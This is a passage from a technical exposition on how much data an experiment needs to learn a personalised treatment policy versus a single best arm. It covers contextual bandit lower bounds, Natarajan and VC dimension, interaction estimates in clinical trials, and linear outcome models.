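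4. The two problems differ only in the outcomes of that other arm, and each trial of it yields on average 32ε² of evidence. To behave differently in the two cases, the method must try the arm a number of times proportional to 1/ε².
5. The same holds for each of the K − 1 inferior arms, so the context has to supply about K/ε² participants.
6. Only one participant in |C| comes from this context, and the experimenter cannot choose who arrives. The whole experiment therefore needs about |C|·K/ε² participants.

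Because of step 6, even one context that the method has to get right determines how long the whole experiment runs. The experimenter has to wait for enough people from that context, and people from other contexts keep arriving in the meantime.

Step 3 assumes that the method does not favour an arm because of its label. This assumption loses no generality, since an experimenter can shuffle the labels at random within each context before starting, and any method then treats the arms alike.

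The other part of the bound comes from problems in which the whole population shares one context. Choosing a policy is then the same as choosing an arm, which takes at least about K·log(1/δ)/ε² observations in the worst case. A method that works on every problem must handle both kinds, so it needs at least the larger of the two numbers, which is at least half their sum. Li and colleagues state the theorem for exact identification, but their argument covers any (ε, δ) guarantee with δ below about 1/8. Up to constants, every method that gives such a guarantee for the unrestricted class needs at least K·(|C| + log(1/δ))/ε² participants in the worst case.

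The lower bound also applies to adaptive methods, and equal assignment already matches it up to a logarithmic factor. Adapting the assignment therefore cannot improve the worst-case rate by more than that factor, though it may help more when the problem is easier than the worst case.

The factor K is less firmly established than the factor log(|Π|/δ). Erez, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multiclass and Sparse Contextual Bandits*, studied problems in which most arms yield nothing. Outcomes lie between 0 and 1, and in each context the outcomes of all the arms together sum to at most s. In this case the number of participants needed is

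(s/ε² + K/ε) · log(|Π|/δ),

up to logarithmic factors, and they proved that no method can do better. Suppose a shop recommends one of 100 products and each customer would buy exactly one of them. With ε = 0.05, the expression in brackets is 400 + 2,000 = 2,400, compared with 40,000 for K/ε². To get this saving, the experimenter spends the first part of the experiment finding assignment probabilities that make the estimates precise for all policies at once, and then uses these probabilities to estimate the values. The saving leaves the logarithm of the class size untouched. A shop that wants one product for everybody benefits from the same reduction, so the policy keeps its disadvantage.

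### Counting choices instead of policies

The union bound gives no finite bound for rules that switch from one arm to another at a single age, because there are infinitely many possible ages and so log|Π| is infinite. But the data cannot distinguish most of these rules. If 1,000 participants all have different ages, the rules that give arm 1 below a cut-off and arm 2 above it produce only 1,001 different assignments, out of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible ones.

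The Natarajan dimension captures this limit. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which deals with policies for sequences of decisions, extends a union-bound argument to infinite classes by replacing log|Π| with the Natarajan dimension and further logarithmic factors. Erez and colleagues also have a version of their result for classes of finite Natarajan dimension.

The dimension M is the largest number of contexts at which a class of policies can choose freely between two arms. It is |C| for the unrestricted class and 1 for constant policies, which cannot give arm 1 in one context and arm 2 in another. Rules that switch arms at a single age have M = 2 if they can switch in either direction. They can make any pair of choices for a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old, but they cannot give arm 1 to both and arm 2 to a 45-year-old.

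Kato and colleagues used the dimension to bound what an adaptive experiment with a fixed number of participants, T, can achieve. For any policy class of dimension M, there is a distribution of contexts for which the worst-case expected simple regret is at least

(1/8) · E[√(M · Σₐ σₐ²(X))] / √T,

apart from terms that vanish faster as T grows. Here σₐ²(X) is the variance of the outcome of arm a in context X, and E averages over contexts. The bound holds for methods that, in the limit, choose among the arms with equal probability when all of them are equally good.

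If every variance is 1, the bound is √(MK/T)/8, so an experimenter who wants an expected regret of at most ε needs at least MK/(64ε²) participants. This is proportional to M, so the lower bound for choosing an arm separately in each of fifty contexts is fifty times the bound for choosing one arm for everyone. The earlier ratio was 18 because the (ε, δ) guarantee adds a log(1/δ) term to both sides of the comparison, which expected regret does not.

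The factor of fifty also follows from a direct calculation for two arms with normal outcomes, unit noise and equal assignment. Picking the wrong arm loses little when the gap between the arms' means is tiny, and a large gap rarely leads to a mistake, so the expected loss is largest at a gap in between. With T participants, that gap is about 1.5/√T. The experimenter then picks the wrong arm 23% of the time, for an expected loss of 0.34/√T. If fifty equally common contexts each supply T/50 participants, the worst expected loss in each is 0.34·√(50/T), and so is the average across contexts. Bringing that average down to 0.34/√T takes fifty times as many participants. The table gives the number of participants needed for an expected loss of at most 0.02 and includes the guarantee that Kato and colleagues proved for their own method.

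| | One arm for everyone (M = 1) | Free choice in fifty contexts (M = 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for adaptive methods | 160 | 7,800 |
| Direct calculation, equal assignment | 290 | 14,500 |
| Guarantee for Kato and colleagues' method | 13 billion | 78 billion |

The direct calculation comes within a factor of two of the lower bound. The guarantee in the last row is useless for planning an experiment, although its method probably performs far better than the proof can show. The row's two entries differ only by a factor of six because a large constant outweighs the effect of M. Kato and colleagues call their method optimal in the sense that its regret shrinks at the same rate as the lower bound. With three or more arms, even that holds only up to a further logarithmic factor.

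Hiding the answer separately at each of M contexts also works for other kinds of data. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) studies experiments that collect preferences instead of measured outcomes. Its lower bound also depends on the Natarajan dimension, and its proof averages the regret over 2ᴹ problems, one for each way of assigning yes-or-no answers to the M contexts. No method can have small average regret over these problems.

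### Learning a policy from an experiment that is already over

Economists derived much the same rates for experiments with fixed assignment probabilities. Kitagawa and Tetenov (2018), in *Who Should Be Treated?*, studied *empirical welfare maximisation*, in which the analyst uses data from a finished experiment to estimate the value of every policy in the class, then chooses the policy with the highest estimate. When every treatment is equally likely to be assigned, this is the procedure from the union-bound argument.

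They measure the richness of a class by its *VC dimension*, v, which is the same as the Natarajan dimension when there are two arms. Suppose outcomes vary over a range of width B, and everyone has a probability of at least p of receiving each arm. In the 2017 working-paper version, they prove that the worst-case expected regret of their method is at most

C₁ · (B/p) · √(v/n),

where n is the number of participants and C₁ is a constant. They also prove that no method can have a worst-case regret below about 0.03·B·√(v/n) once n is at least 16v. The sample needed for a given regret is again proportional to the dimension of the class. If the policy assigns an arm according to whether a weighted sum of d characteristics exceeds a threshold, and the analyst chooses the weights and the threshold, then v = d + 1. With five characteristics v is 6, even though such characteristics can define millions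 of contexts.

The upper bound relies on the fact that the chosen policy has the highest estimated value, so its true value can fall short of the best policy's by at most twice the largest estimation error in the class. In a richer class, some estimate is more likely to be far off, which makes a poor policy more likely to look like the best one, a problem known as overfitting.

Under these bounds, regret shrinks more slowly if the experimenter adds contexts as the sample grows. When Kitagawa and Tetenov let v grow in proportion to n^λ, regret shrinks only as n^(−(1−λ)/2). For example, if v grows like the square root of the sample size, regret shrinks as n^(−1/4). Halving it then takes sixteen times as many participants, rather than the four times needed when v is fixed.

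Worst-case regret falls faster under two further assumptions. The class must contain the policy that picks the best arm in every context, and few people can have effects close to zero. Specifically, the share of people whose effect is smaller than t in absolute value must shrink at least as fast as t^α. Worst-case regret then falls at the rate (v/n)^((1+α)/(2+α)). For α = 1, which holds for instance if the effects have a bounded density, the sample needed for a regret of ε grows as v/ε^1.5 instead of v/ε². If nobody has an effect near zero, the growth approaches v/ε. These assumptions reduce the data a policy needs, but the required sample is still proportional to the dimension v, so a richer class needs more data.

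### The benchmark behind the comparison

A policy with small regret can still perform poorly if the benchmark policy does. Kitagawa and Tetenov measure regret against the best policy in the chosen class, and they note that this leaves out what the experimenter might gain from a richer class.

If the benchmark is instead the best arm in every context, whatever class of policies the experimenter uses, then very detailed contexts can make learning impossible. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) reviews a theorem by the economist Jörg Stoye that shows this. Suppose effects can vary without limit from one context to another, and contexts are continuous, like an exact income. Then almost surely no two people share a context, and observing one person tells the experimenter nothing about the best treatment for another. The method with the smallest worst-case regret ignores the data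 and chooses each person's treatment by coin toss. This is the bound for |C| contexts when |C| is infinite. Kitagawa and Tetenov avoid this result by limiting the class of policies and measuring regret against the best policy in that class. Another way to avoid it is to assume that similar contexts have similar effects.

A single arm can also do very badly under the same benchmark. A result by the economist Charles Manski, which Opocher restates, gives sample sizes at which choosing separately in each context has a smaller worst-case regret than pooling the contexts. It applies to two arms and a finite set of contexts whose frequencies the experimenter knows. With fifty equally common contexts, 100 participants, one per arm in each context, are enough for separate choices to have a smaller worst-case regret than a single arm for everyone. This is because, in the worst case for a single arm,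 half the people benefit greatly from one treatment and half from the other, and no amount of data reduces the loss from treating them alike.

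## How the gap depends on effect sizes and rare groups

Worst-case figures assume that the best arm is as hard to find as it could be. In a real experiment, some groups respond strongly, others hardly respond at all, and a few are rare. Li and colleagues defined a quantity, ρ, that measures how hard a particular problem is, whether the goal is to find a single arm or a policy. Depending on the effects, ρ can be dozens of times larger or smaller for the policy than for the single arm.

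### What ρ measures

Let π* be the best policy in the class Π, and let p(a|c) be the probability that the experimenter assigns arm a to a unit with context c. If outcomes scatter around their mean in each context with variance 1, then

ρ = min over p of [ max over π ≠ π* of N(π) / (V(π*) − V(π))² ],

where

N(π) = E[ (1/p(π(c)|c) + 1/p(π*(c)|c)) · 1{π(c) ≠ π*(c)} ].

The last factor is 1 in contexts where the two policies choose different arms and 0 elsewhere.

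The numerator N(π) measures the noise in comparing π with the best policy. After n participants, the estimated difference between their values has variance N(π)/n. Only contexts where the two policies choose different arms add to N(π). In those contexts, each of the two arms adds 1/p, because an arm's average is less precise when fewer participants receive it.

The denominator is the square of the difference the experimenter has to detect. The ratio is therefore the number of participants at which the typical error equals the true difference. The maximum gives the rival policy that is hardest to rule out, and the minimum gives the assignment probabilities that are best for ruling it out.

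With two arms and equal assignment, both values of 1/p are 2, so N(π) = 4q if the policies disagree about a share q of the population. Suppose the better arm leads by Δ in that share. The policies then differ in value by qΔ, and the ratio is

4q / (qΔ)² = 4 / (qΔ²).

A group half as common takes twice as much data, and an effect half as large takes four times as much.

Rare groups would require far more data if the experimenter had to estimate the value of each policy separately. Two estimates with unrelated errors would have a combined variance of 4/n, however small the share in dispute, and the ratio would be 4/(qΔ)². For a group that makes up 1% of the population, that is a hundred times more than if the experimenter estimated the difference directly. Narang, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024) stress in *Sample Complexity Reduction via Policy Difference Estimation in Tabular Reinforcement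 Learning* that, to choose well, the experimenter only has to learn how the policies differ.

### How close the bounds come

Li and colleagues proved that any method that finds the exactly best policy with probability at least 1 − δ needs on average at least

ρ · log(1/(2.4δ))

participants, which is 2.1ρ for δ = 0.05. The proof uses the same change-of-measure argument as the bound for a single arm. The closest alternative problem in which another policy is best shifts the means of the disputed arms just enough to close the difference in value, and it shifts them most where the experimenter has the least data.

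They also gave a method that nearly reaches this bound. It works in stages, and each stage halves the error that it allows. At the start of a stage, the experimenter chooses the assignment probabilities that make the comparisons among the remaining policies precise enough, and at the end drops every policy that is clearly behind. The number of participants is at most about

ρ_ε · log(|Π|/δ),

apart from constants and slowly growing factors, one of which comes from the number of stages. Here ρ_ε is the same as ρ except that any difference in value smaller than ε counts as ε.

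The two bounds differ mainly by log|Π|, which matters little when choosing among a few arms. With ten groups and two arms, however, the unrestricted class has 1,024 policies. For δ = 0.05, log(|Π|/δ) is then 9.9, while the corresponding term in the lower bound is 2.1, and the true requirement lies somewhere between the two bounds.

Contexts can therefore raise the sample size in two ways. If the experimenter tolerates a loss of ε, equal assignment guarantees that ρ_ε is at most 2K/ε² for any number of contexts, and more contexts raise the sample size through log|Π|. This is the worst-case result from the previous section. If the experimenter insists on the exactly best policy, a single rare group with a small effect is enough to make ρ itself very large.

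Li and colleagues assume that the experimenter starts with a large stock of contexts without outcomes, such as a shop's records of its visitors. Narang and colleagues showed that ρ still gives the right rate without this stock, up to terms that matter less as the required precision grows. This is probably because not knowing the mix of contexts adds little noise. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, chance variation in the mix adds at most q to the variance of the comparison (before dividing by n), while N(π) is at least 4q, so the noise rises by at most a quarter.

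This stops being true when the choice of arm affects which contexts come later, as when a rental platform's promotions change which homes remain available. Narang and colleagues constructed a two-step problem in which the two candidate policies differ only in situations that arise with probability at most 3ε. The equivalent of ρ is at most 15 in this problem, yet every method needs at least log(1/(2.4δ))/ε runs because it must also estimate how often those situations arise. For ε = 0.01, that is 100 · log(1/(2.4δ)) runs.

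### One arm for everyone

If the class contains only constant policies, any two of them disagree about the whole population. Varying the assignment probabilities by context cannot help, because the average of 1/p over contexts is smallest when p is the same in all of them. The frequencies of the contexts drop out, and

ρ = min over p of [ max over a ≠ a* of (1/pₐ + 1/pₐ*) / Δₐ² ],

where a* is the best arm and Δₐ is the average gap between it and arm a. For two arms this is 4/Δ².

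For normal outcomes with unit variance, this is exactly half of Garivier and Kaufmann's characteristic time T*. In the earlier four-arm example, T* was 832, so ρ is 416. The factor of 2 doesn't reflect a real difference, because Li and colleagues' proof yields a bound twice as large as the one in their theorem. Constant policies therefore give the usual complexity of finding one best arm.

### A free choice in every context

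The unrestricted class contains policies that are wrong in one context, in several, or in all of them. The ones that are wrong in a single context are the hardest to rule out. Suppose one mistake contributes noise N₁ and a loss of L₁, and another contributes N₂ and L₂. A policy that makes both has the ratio

(N₁ + N₂) / (L₁ + L₂)²,

which is never larger than the greater of N₁/L₁² and N₂/L₂². Extra mistakes make a policy easier to recognise as inferior, because the losses add up before they are squared.

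The experimenter therefore only needs to consider one context at a time. If context c has frequency ν_c and ρ_c is the complexity of finding the best arm within it, then

ρ = max over c of ρ_c / ν_c.

With two arms, this is the maximum over contexts of 4/(ν_c Δ_c²), where Δ_c is the gap in context c. It is a maximum rather than a sum because participants from all contexts arrive over the same period.

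The table gives 4/(ν_c Δ_c²) for several kinds of hardest group.

| Share of the population | Effect 0.3 | Effect 0.1 | Effect 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89 | 800 | 3,200 |
| 10% | 444 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| 1% | 4,444 | 40,000 | 160,000 |

### Ten groups that all do best on the same arm

Suppose there are ten equally common groups, and arm 1 beats arm 2 by 0.3 in nine of them and by 0.1 in the tenth. With equal assignment to the two arms and noise with a standard deviation of 1, the two tasks compare as follows.

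- For the single arm, the average gap is 0.9 · 0.3 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.28, and ρ = 4/0.28² ≈ 51.
- For the policy, the tenth group is the hardest, and ρ = 10 · 4/0.1² = 4,000.

Finding the best policy takes 78 times as much data as finding the best single arm, even though the best policy is to give everyone arm 1. For 95% confidence, the simple calculation with known gaps gives about 140 participants for the single arm and 10,800 for the policy. Changing how participants are assigned would not reduce either number, because equal assignment is already best for two equally noisy arms.

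An experimenter who stops after 140 participants and recommends arm 1 for everyone will usually have chosen the best policy, but won't know that it is the best. The other 10,660 participants are needed only to confirm that arm 1 is also best for the tenth group. If that group made up 1% of the population instead of 10%, ρ would fall to 45 for the single arm and rise to 40,000 for the policy.

Cruder measures of difficulty would overstate how much data is needed. According to Li and colleagues, an early analysis of cumulative regret used only the smallest difference in value between the best policy and any other. That difference is 0.01 here, so a bound that allowed for the full noise of the experiment would be 4/0.01² = 40,000. Using ρ gives a tenth of that, because the policies being compared differ for only a tenth of the population, and only that tenth adds noise to the comparison.

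Tolerating a small loss removes most of the data needed. Choosing the wrong arm in the tenth group lowers the policy's value by only 0.01, so an experimenter who accepts that loss can ignore the group. The ratio for the other nine groups is 10 · 4/0.3² = 444, about nine times the single arm's 51. The difference in participants is larger because the experimenter must choose correctly in all nine groups at once. Doing so with 95% confidence takes about 2,850 participants, twenty times as many as for the single arm.

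Recruiting by group reduces the number of participants needed, even for exact identification. If the experimenter can choose which groups participants come from, the total is proportional to the sum of 4/Δ_c² over the groups, whatever their frequencies. In the example, this is 9 · 44.4 + 400 = 800 instead of the 4,000 needed when people arrive by chance, and half of the participants come from the tenth group. If that group makes up only 1% of the population, the total is still 800, compared with 40,000 when people arrive by chance.

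Brunskill and colleagues studied an extreme case of this kind. One common context makes up nearly the whole population, and the arms do equally well in it. Each of the d − 1 other contexts has a frequency of 1/d², and one arm is much better there. For d = 50, these 49 contexts make up about 2% of the population. Their method deliberately recruits from rare contexts, and its regret bound is lower by a factor of √d than the bounds for earlier practical methods that wait for participants to arrive. Since regret falls with the square root of the sample size, reaching the same bound takes fewer participants by a factor of d. In their simulations, the advantage also grew as d rose from 5 to 50. The experimenter needs to know roughly how common each context is to plan recruitment and to weight the groups correctly afterwards.

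### When the policy takes less data than the arm

In the earlier example with two groups, arm 1 beats arm 2 by 0.5 in one half of the population and loses by 0.4 in the other. By the same formulas, learning the policy now takes less data than choosing the one best treatment.

- For the single arm, the average gap is 0.05, and ρ = 4/0.05² = 1,600.
- For the policy, the second group is the harder one, and ρ = 2 · 4/0.4² = 50.

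To be 95% confident that the policy is right for both groups, the experimenter needs about 160 participants, compared with the 4,300 calculated earlier for choosing the single best treatment.

Choosing among all four policies can be easier than choosing between the two that give everyone the same arm. Once it is clear that the first group does better on arm 1 and the second on arm 2, an experimenter who can treat the groups differently knows the best policy. An experimenter who must pick a single arm still has to learn whether the first group gains more from arm 1 than the second group loses, and this takes precise estimates when the two effects are nearly equal.

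The reversal cannot happen if the best policy is itself a constant policy, because a richer class then adds policies to rule out without changing the best one, so ρ can only rise or stay the same. With two arms, a reversal therefore requires effects of opposite sign, but opposite signs are not sufficient. For example, if arm 1 leads by 0.3 in nine of ten groups and trails by 0.1 in the tenth, ρ is 4/0.26² ≈ 59 for choosing the single best arm and 4,000 for learning the best policy, and the gain from personalisation is 0.01.

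For two arms, the policy has the smaller ρ exactly when

|average effect| < √ν_c · |Δ_c| in every context c.

For a reversal to occur with two equally common groups, the average effect must be less than 71% of the smaller of the two group effects. The limit falls to 32% with ten groups and 14% with fifty. With more groups, the effects have to cancel out more closely, so reversals are most plausible with a few large groups that respond in opposite ways.

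The reversal also depends on requiring exact identification. If the experimenter tolerates a loss of 0.05, choosing a single arm needs no data, because the arms differ by only 0.05. Learning the policy still needs as much data as before, because each of the other three policies loses at least 0.20.

This doesn't make the single arm the better target, because the two guarantees refer to different benchmarks, and for about 160 participants the experimenter also gets the personalisation gain of 0.20.

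### The classical cost of interactions

Statisticians who design clinical trials have long warned that estimating an *interaction* (a difference in a treatment's effect between groups) takes more data than estimating the *main effect* (the average effect). *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2018) compares how precisely an experiment can estimate the two.

Suppose N participants are split equally between two arms and two groups, and outcomes have standard deviation σ. The estimated main effect compares two averages of N/2 participants each, so its standard error is

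√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N.

The estimated interaction is the effect in one group minus the effect in the other. It combines four averages of N/4 participants each, and its standard error is

√(4 · σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N.

The standard error of the interaction estimate is twice that of the main effect estimate, so the experimenter needs four times as many participants to estimate an interaction as large as the main effect with the same relative precision. If the interaction is half as large as the main effect, the experimenter needs 16 times as many. In general, the number of participants must be multiplied by (2 · main effect / interaction)².

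When an interaction is half as large as the main effect, the treatment effects in the two groups are fairly similar. In Gelman's example, the main effect is 0.6 and the interaction is 0.3, so the effect is 0.45 for women and 0.75 for men. If the effects were 0.3 and 0.9, the interaction would be as large as the main effect and the sample-size factor would be 4. Gelman considers half a useful starting point and expects some interactions to be larger than the main effect.

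Simulated trials match this arithmetic. In *Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials*, Brookes, Whitley and colleagues (2001) found that detecting an interaction as large as the overall effect took 4 times as much data as detecting the overall effect itself. An interaction below 20% of the overall effect took at least 100 times as much, and the formula gives (2/0.2)² = 100 at 20%. An interaction at least twice as large as the overall effect was no harder to detect than the overall effect.

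Trials planned only to detect an overall effect are severely short of data for detecting interactions. *Power* is the probability of getting a statistically significant result when an effect is real. *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials* (Brookes, Whitely and colleagues, 2004) reported that a trial with 80% power for the overall effect has only 29% power for an interaction of the same size. Gelman calculates that power falls to 10% for an interaction half as large, and that the few estimates that reach significance are on average more than three times too large.

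### Why detecting an interaction is not the same as choosing well

To learn a policy, an experimenter needs to know which arm is better in each group. The size of the difference in effects between groups matters only if the better arm also differs. The next table compares the two tasks for two equally common groups. The first three rows use effects from Gelman's 2023 follow-up, also titled *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, and the last row is the two-group example multiplied by 100. The data requirements are multiples of the amount needed to find the best single arm.

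| Effects in the two groups | Main effect | Interaction | Data to detect the interaction | Data to find the exactly best policy | Personalisation gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 and 25 | 20 | 10 | 16 | 3.6 | 0 |
| 10 and 30 | 20 | 20 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 0 and 40 | 20 | 40 | 1 | unlimited | 0 |
| 50 and −40 | 5 | 90 | 1/81 | 1/32 | 20 |

In the first three rows, the interaction becomes easier to detect while the best policy becomes harder to identify. As the effects move apart, the smaller one approaches zero, so it becomes harder to tell which arm is better in that group, and choosing the wrong one matters less. With effects of 0 and 40, the two arms are equally good in the first group, so identifying a better one is impossible and unnecessary.

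The better arm differs between the two groups only in the last row, which trial statisticians call a *qualitative interaction*. The two effects nearly cancel in the average there, so the best single arm is harder to find than either the interaction or the policy.

Gelman wrote in a follow-up that the 16-fold rule concerns statistical power and does not cover other goals, so it was not meant for choosing an arm. To choose an arm for one half of the sample, the experimenter needs only the effect in that half, which has a standard error of 2√2 · σ/√N. When Gelman simulated 1,000 observations with a standard deviation of 10, the standard errors were 0.63 for the main effect, 0.89 for the effect in one group and 1.26 for the interaction. For effects of equal size, choosing an arm for one half of the population therefore takes twice as much data as choosing one for the whole population, and detecting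 an interaction of that size takes four times as much.

An experimenter who tests each group separately and gives the new treatment only where the result is significant can also make bad choices. Suppose the effect is the same in both halves of the population and the trial has 80% power overall. Each half then has about 51% power, so the result is significant in exactly one half about 50% of the time, in both about 26% of the time, and in neither about 24% of the time. On average, the rule withholds a beneficial treatment from nearly half the population. If the experimenter instead picks the arm with the higher average in each half, the choice is wrong in a given half only 2.4% of the time.

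Brookes and colleagues saw the same pattern in their 2001 simulations. When effects did not differ between groups, separate tests in each group wrongly indicated a difference in 7% to 66% of cases, most often because the effect was significant in only one group. A formal test of the interaction gave a false positive in 5% of cases, as expected, and they recommend relying on that test.

That advice helps researchers avoid claiming differences that do not exist, but it doesn't settle what a doctor should prescribe. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* warns that the interaction test is of limited use for treatment decisions, and that a non-significant result may falsely suggest that the effect is consistent across groups. A small trial can easily miss a group that does worse on the new treatment. In a very large trial, the test can be significant even when everyone does best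 on the same treatment.

An experimenter may still have good reasons to demand strong evidence before giving different groups different treatments. Separate treatments can be expensive to administer, and an established drug may have a better-known safety record. If the outcome measure includes these drawbacks, the effect in each group shifts, and the formulas for ρ apply to the shifted effects. For example, subtracting 0.1 from the new treatment's outcome turns effects of 0.3 and 0.05 in two groups into 0.2 and −0.05. The best policy then gives the new treatment only to the first group, even though it helps both.

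## How similarity between contexts reduces the cost of a policy

The calculations so far treat contexts as unrelated, so the outcomes of 40-year-olds are not used to learn about 41-year-olds. Learning a policy then takes a lot of data with fifty groups and is impossible with a continuous characteristic such as income. But contexts usually resemble one another, and an experimenter who assumes how they are similar can learn about many contexts from each outcome, at the risk that the assumption is wrong.

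### A linear model of outcomes

The assumption that theorists have studied most is that the mean outcome is a weighted sum of d known features:

r(c, a) = φ₁(c, a)·θ₁ + … + φ_d(c, a)·θ_d.

The features φ describe the pairing of context c with arm a. The weights θ are unknown, but they are the same for every context and every arm. Suppose a shop wants to recommend one of 1,000 products to each customer. It describes each pairing of customer and product by ten features, including the price relative to what the customer usually spends. A young customer's reaction to an expensive coat then helps predict an older customer's reaction to expensive shoes, because both depend on the weight of relative price. After the experiment, the shop estimates the ten weights and recommends to each customer the product with the highest predicted outcome.

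In *Design of Experiments for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits*, Zanette, Dong and colleagues (2021) showed that about d²/ε² participants are enough to learn a policy within ε of the best on average, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If there are very many pairings of context and arm, no method can do better in the worst case.

The first factor of d in d²/ε² arises because the experimenter has to estimate d weights from T participants. Each weight gets roughly T/d participants' worth of information, so a typical prediction has a variance of about d/T. The second factor arises because the experimenter picks the arm with the highest prediction, which is often an arm whose prediction is too high. To guard against every way the d weights might be off, the experimenter has to allow for errors about √d times the typical size. The loss is then at most about √(d · d/T), which equals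 ε when T = d²/ε².

With fewer pairings of contexts and arms, the logarithm of the number of pairings can replace the second factor of d, the number of features. For a million contexts and 1,000 arms, this logarithm is about 21, so the replacement lowers the rate only if there are more than 21 features.

The rate d²/ε² doesn't depend directly on the number of contexts or arms, but d grows with the number of arms if they don't share weights. If a trial compares three drugs, and each has its own baseline and its own weights for ten patient characteristics, then d = 33. If each of the shop's 1,000 products had its own ten weights, d would be 10,000.

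### Giving the single arm the same advantage

In the shop's original problem, with ten features and 1,000 products, the policy needs on the order of 100/ε² participants. Finding one best product takes on the order of 1,000/ε² if the shop ignores the features. A fair comparison lets the shop use the features here too, because a product's average outcome is the weighted sum of its average features. The general bound of Li and colleagues for linear outcomes, applied to the K constant policies, then gives about d·log(K/δ)/ε² participants.

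The table compares the rates for δ = 0.05 in units of 1/ε², ignoring constants and logarithms of 1/ε. In the last row, the experimenter considers only policies that pick the arm with the highest weighted sum of features, but does not assume that outcomes follow such a sum.

| Target and assumption | Rate | Shop: d = 10, K = 1,000 | Trial: d = 33, K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single arm, no features | K·log(1/δ) | 3,000 | 9 |
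| Single arm, linear outcomes | d·log(K/δ) | 99 | 135 |
| Policy, linear outcomes | d·(d + log(1/δ)) | 130 | 1,188 |
| Linear policy, any outcomes | K·(d + log(1/δ)) | 13,000 | 108 |

When both searches use the features, learning the shop's policy takes about a third more data than finding the single best product. In the drug trial, the features do not help to find the single best drug, and learning the policy takes about twelve times as much data (108 against 9).

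Assuming linear outcomes does not improve the trial's worst-case rate either, because the experimenter can get the lower figure of 108 without that assumption. In the shop, the assumption cuts the data needed to learn the policy a hundredfold. Li and colleagues draw the same contrast, noting that assuming a correct outcome model can save a great deal of data when there are many more arms than features.

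### Planning assignments from contexts alone

The experimenter gets the linear rate only if the assignments provide information about all the weights. In a linear model, the uncertainty of a prediction depends on which pairings the experimenter has tried, not on the outcomes. Zanette and colleagues use this to plan the whole experiment before collecting any outcomes.

1. Take a list of past contexts without outcomes, such as customer records.
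2. Go through the list, and for each context calculate how uncertain every arm's prediction would be, given the pairings already in the plan. Add the most uncertain arm to the plan.
3. Update the rule that measures this uncertainty only when the planned information has doubled, which leaves a short list of assignment rules.
4. During the experiment, pick one of these rules at random for each participant, in proportion to how long it was in use during planning, and assign the arm it selects.
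5. At the end, estimate the weights with *ridge regression*, which pulls them slightly towards zero, and recommend the arm with the highest predicted outcome in each context.

Nobody has to update the assignments while the experiment runs, so many clinics or schools can collect data at the same time. The design still reaches the worst-case rate, which means updating the assignments in response to outcomes could improve that rate by at most logarithmic factors.

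The design needs between about d²/ε² and d³/ε² past contexts, depending on how strongly the regression pulls the weights towards zero. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is on the order of 10,000 to 100,000, alongside 10,000 participants. Without past contexts, no method can do much better than random assignment, and the number of participants needed may grow exponentially with d. Planning is unnecessary when contexts share no structure, because assigning all arms equally often is then already optimal among designs that do not react to outcomes, as Zanette and colleagues note.

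They tested the design on data from a Yahoo ranking competition, where the contexts are search queries, the arms are up to 20 documents, and the outcome is a relevance grade from 0 to 4. Although the grades do not follow a linear model exactly, the planned design matched or beat random assignment, and its lead was largest when there were few observations.

### Recruiting the most informative contexts

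In the setting Zanette and colleagues study, the experimenter chooses the arms but takes contexts as they arrive. Brunskill and colleagues proved that under this restriction, the expected prediction variance, averaged over the population, is at least d/T no matter how the experimenter assigns the arms.

The simplest case, in which each context has its own weight, shows why. A context with population share p supplies pT participants, so its prediction has a variance of 1/(pT). The average multiplies this variance by p, so each context adds 1/T, whether it is common or rare, and all d contexts together add d/T.

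If the experimenter can choose the proportion w_c of participants recruited from each context c, the average variance becomes the sum of p_c/(w_c·T), which is smallest when w_c is proportional to √p_c. In the extreme population described earlier, with one common context and 49 rare ones, the best plan draws half of the participants from the rare contexts. The average variance falls from 50/T to 3.9/T, so the same guarantee needs about a thirteenth of the participants. For d = 50, the √d improvement in regret amounts to this reduction. Brunskill and colleagues' method computes the best proportions of context–arm pairs for any set of features, also before the experiment starts. In the worst case, choosing the contexts does not improve the rate.

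Part of this improvement is in the guarantee rather than in the regret itself. *Active Context Selection Improves Simple Regret in Contextual Bandits* (Shahverdikondori, Etesami and Kiyavash, 2026) derives the regret for unrelated contexts up to constant factors. The best recruitment shares are proportional to p^(2/3), which lowers worst-case regret by a factor of at most about k^(1/4) for k contexts, and not at all when all contexts are equally common. For the same extreme population, these rates imply that recruitment saves about half of the participants rather than twelve thirteenths. The figure of twelve thirteenths comes from averaging squared errors, which lets a few very uncertain rare contexts dominate even though they contribute little to the loss. The estimate of one half assumes that every context supplies plenty of participants. In a small experiment that waits for people to arrive,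 some rare contexts may never appear, so recruitment probably helps more.

Brunskill and colleagues also tested their method on real data. In one test, they used records of 5,650 patients, with 31 characteristics each, to choose a low, medium or high dose of warfarin. The best single dose would be wrong for 38% of the patients. To reach a similar error rate, their method often needed 5,000 fewer observations than methods that took patients as they came. In a second test, which recommended one of five jokes to each of 2,000 users, it sometimes needed 1,500 fewer observations.

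The reduction in data needed for warfarin may be harder to achieve in a real trial, because the simulation drew from about 17,000 pairings of patient and dose and could observe the same patient at several doses. But the method does not require exact knowledge of the population. The results were similar when the researchers estimated the mix of contexts from a random sample a quarter the size of the population.

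### When the linear model is wrong

A wrong model can make a personalised policy worse than giving everyone the same arm. Suppose there are three equally common age bands, and arm 1 beats arm 2 by 0.1 in the youngest, 0.1 in the middle and 1.0 in the oldest. Giving everyone arm 1 is the best policy, and it improves the average outcome by 0.40 compared with arm 2. A straight line fitted to the three effects predicts −0.05, 0.40 and 0.85. A policy based on this line gives the youngest band arm 2, which reduces the improvement to 0.37. Adding participants does not help, because it only makes the estimate of the wrong line more precise.

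Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, measured how much damage a small error in the model can do. They considered the search for a single arm when every arm's mean outcome lies within η of a linear model, and they left out noise to isolate the effect of the error. By trying at most about 4d·log(log d) + 16 well-chosen arms, the experimenter can find one whose shortfall is no more than about

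2η · (1 + √(2d)).

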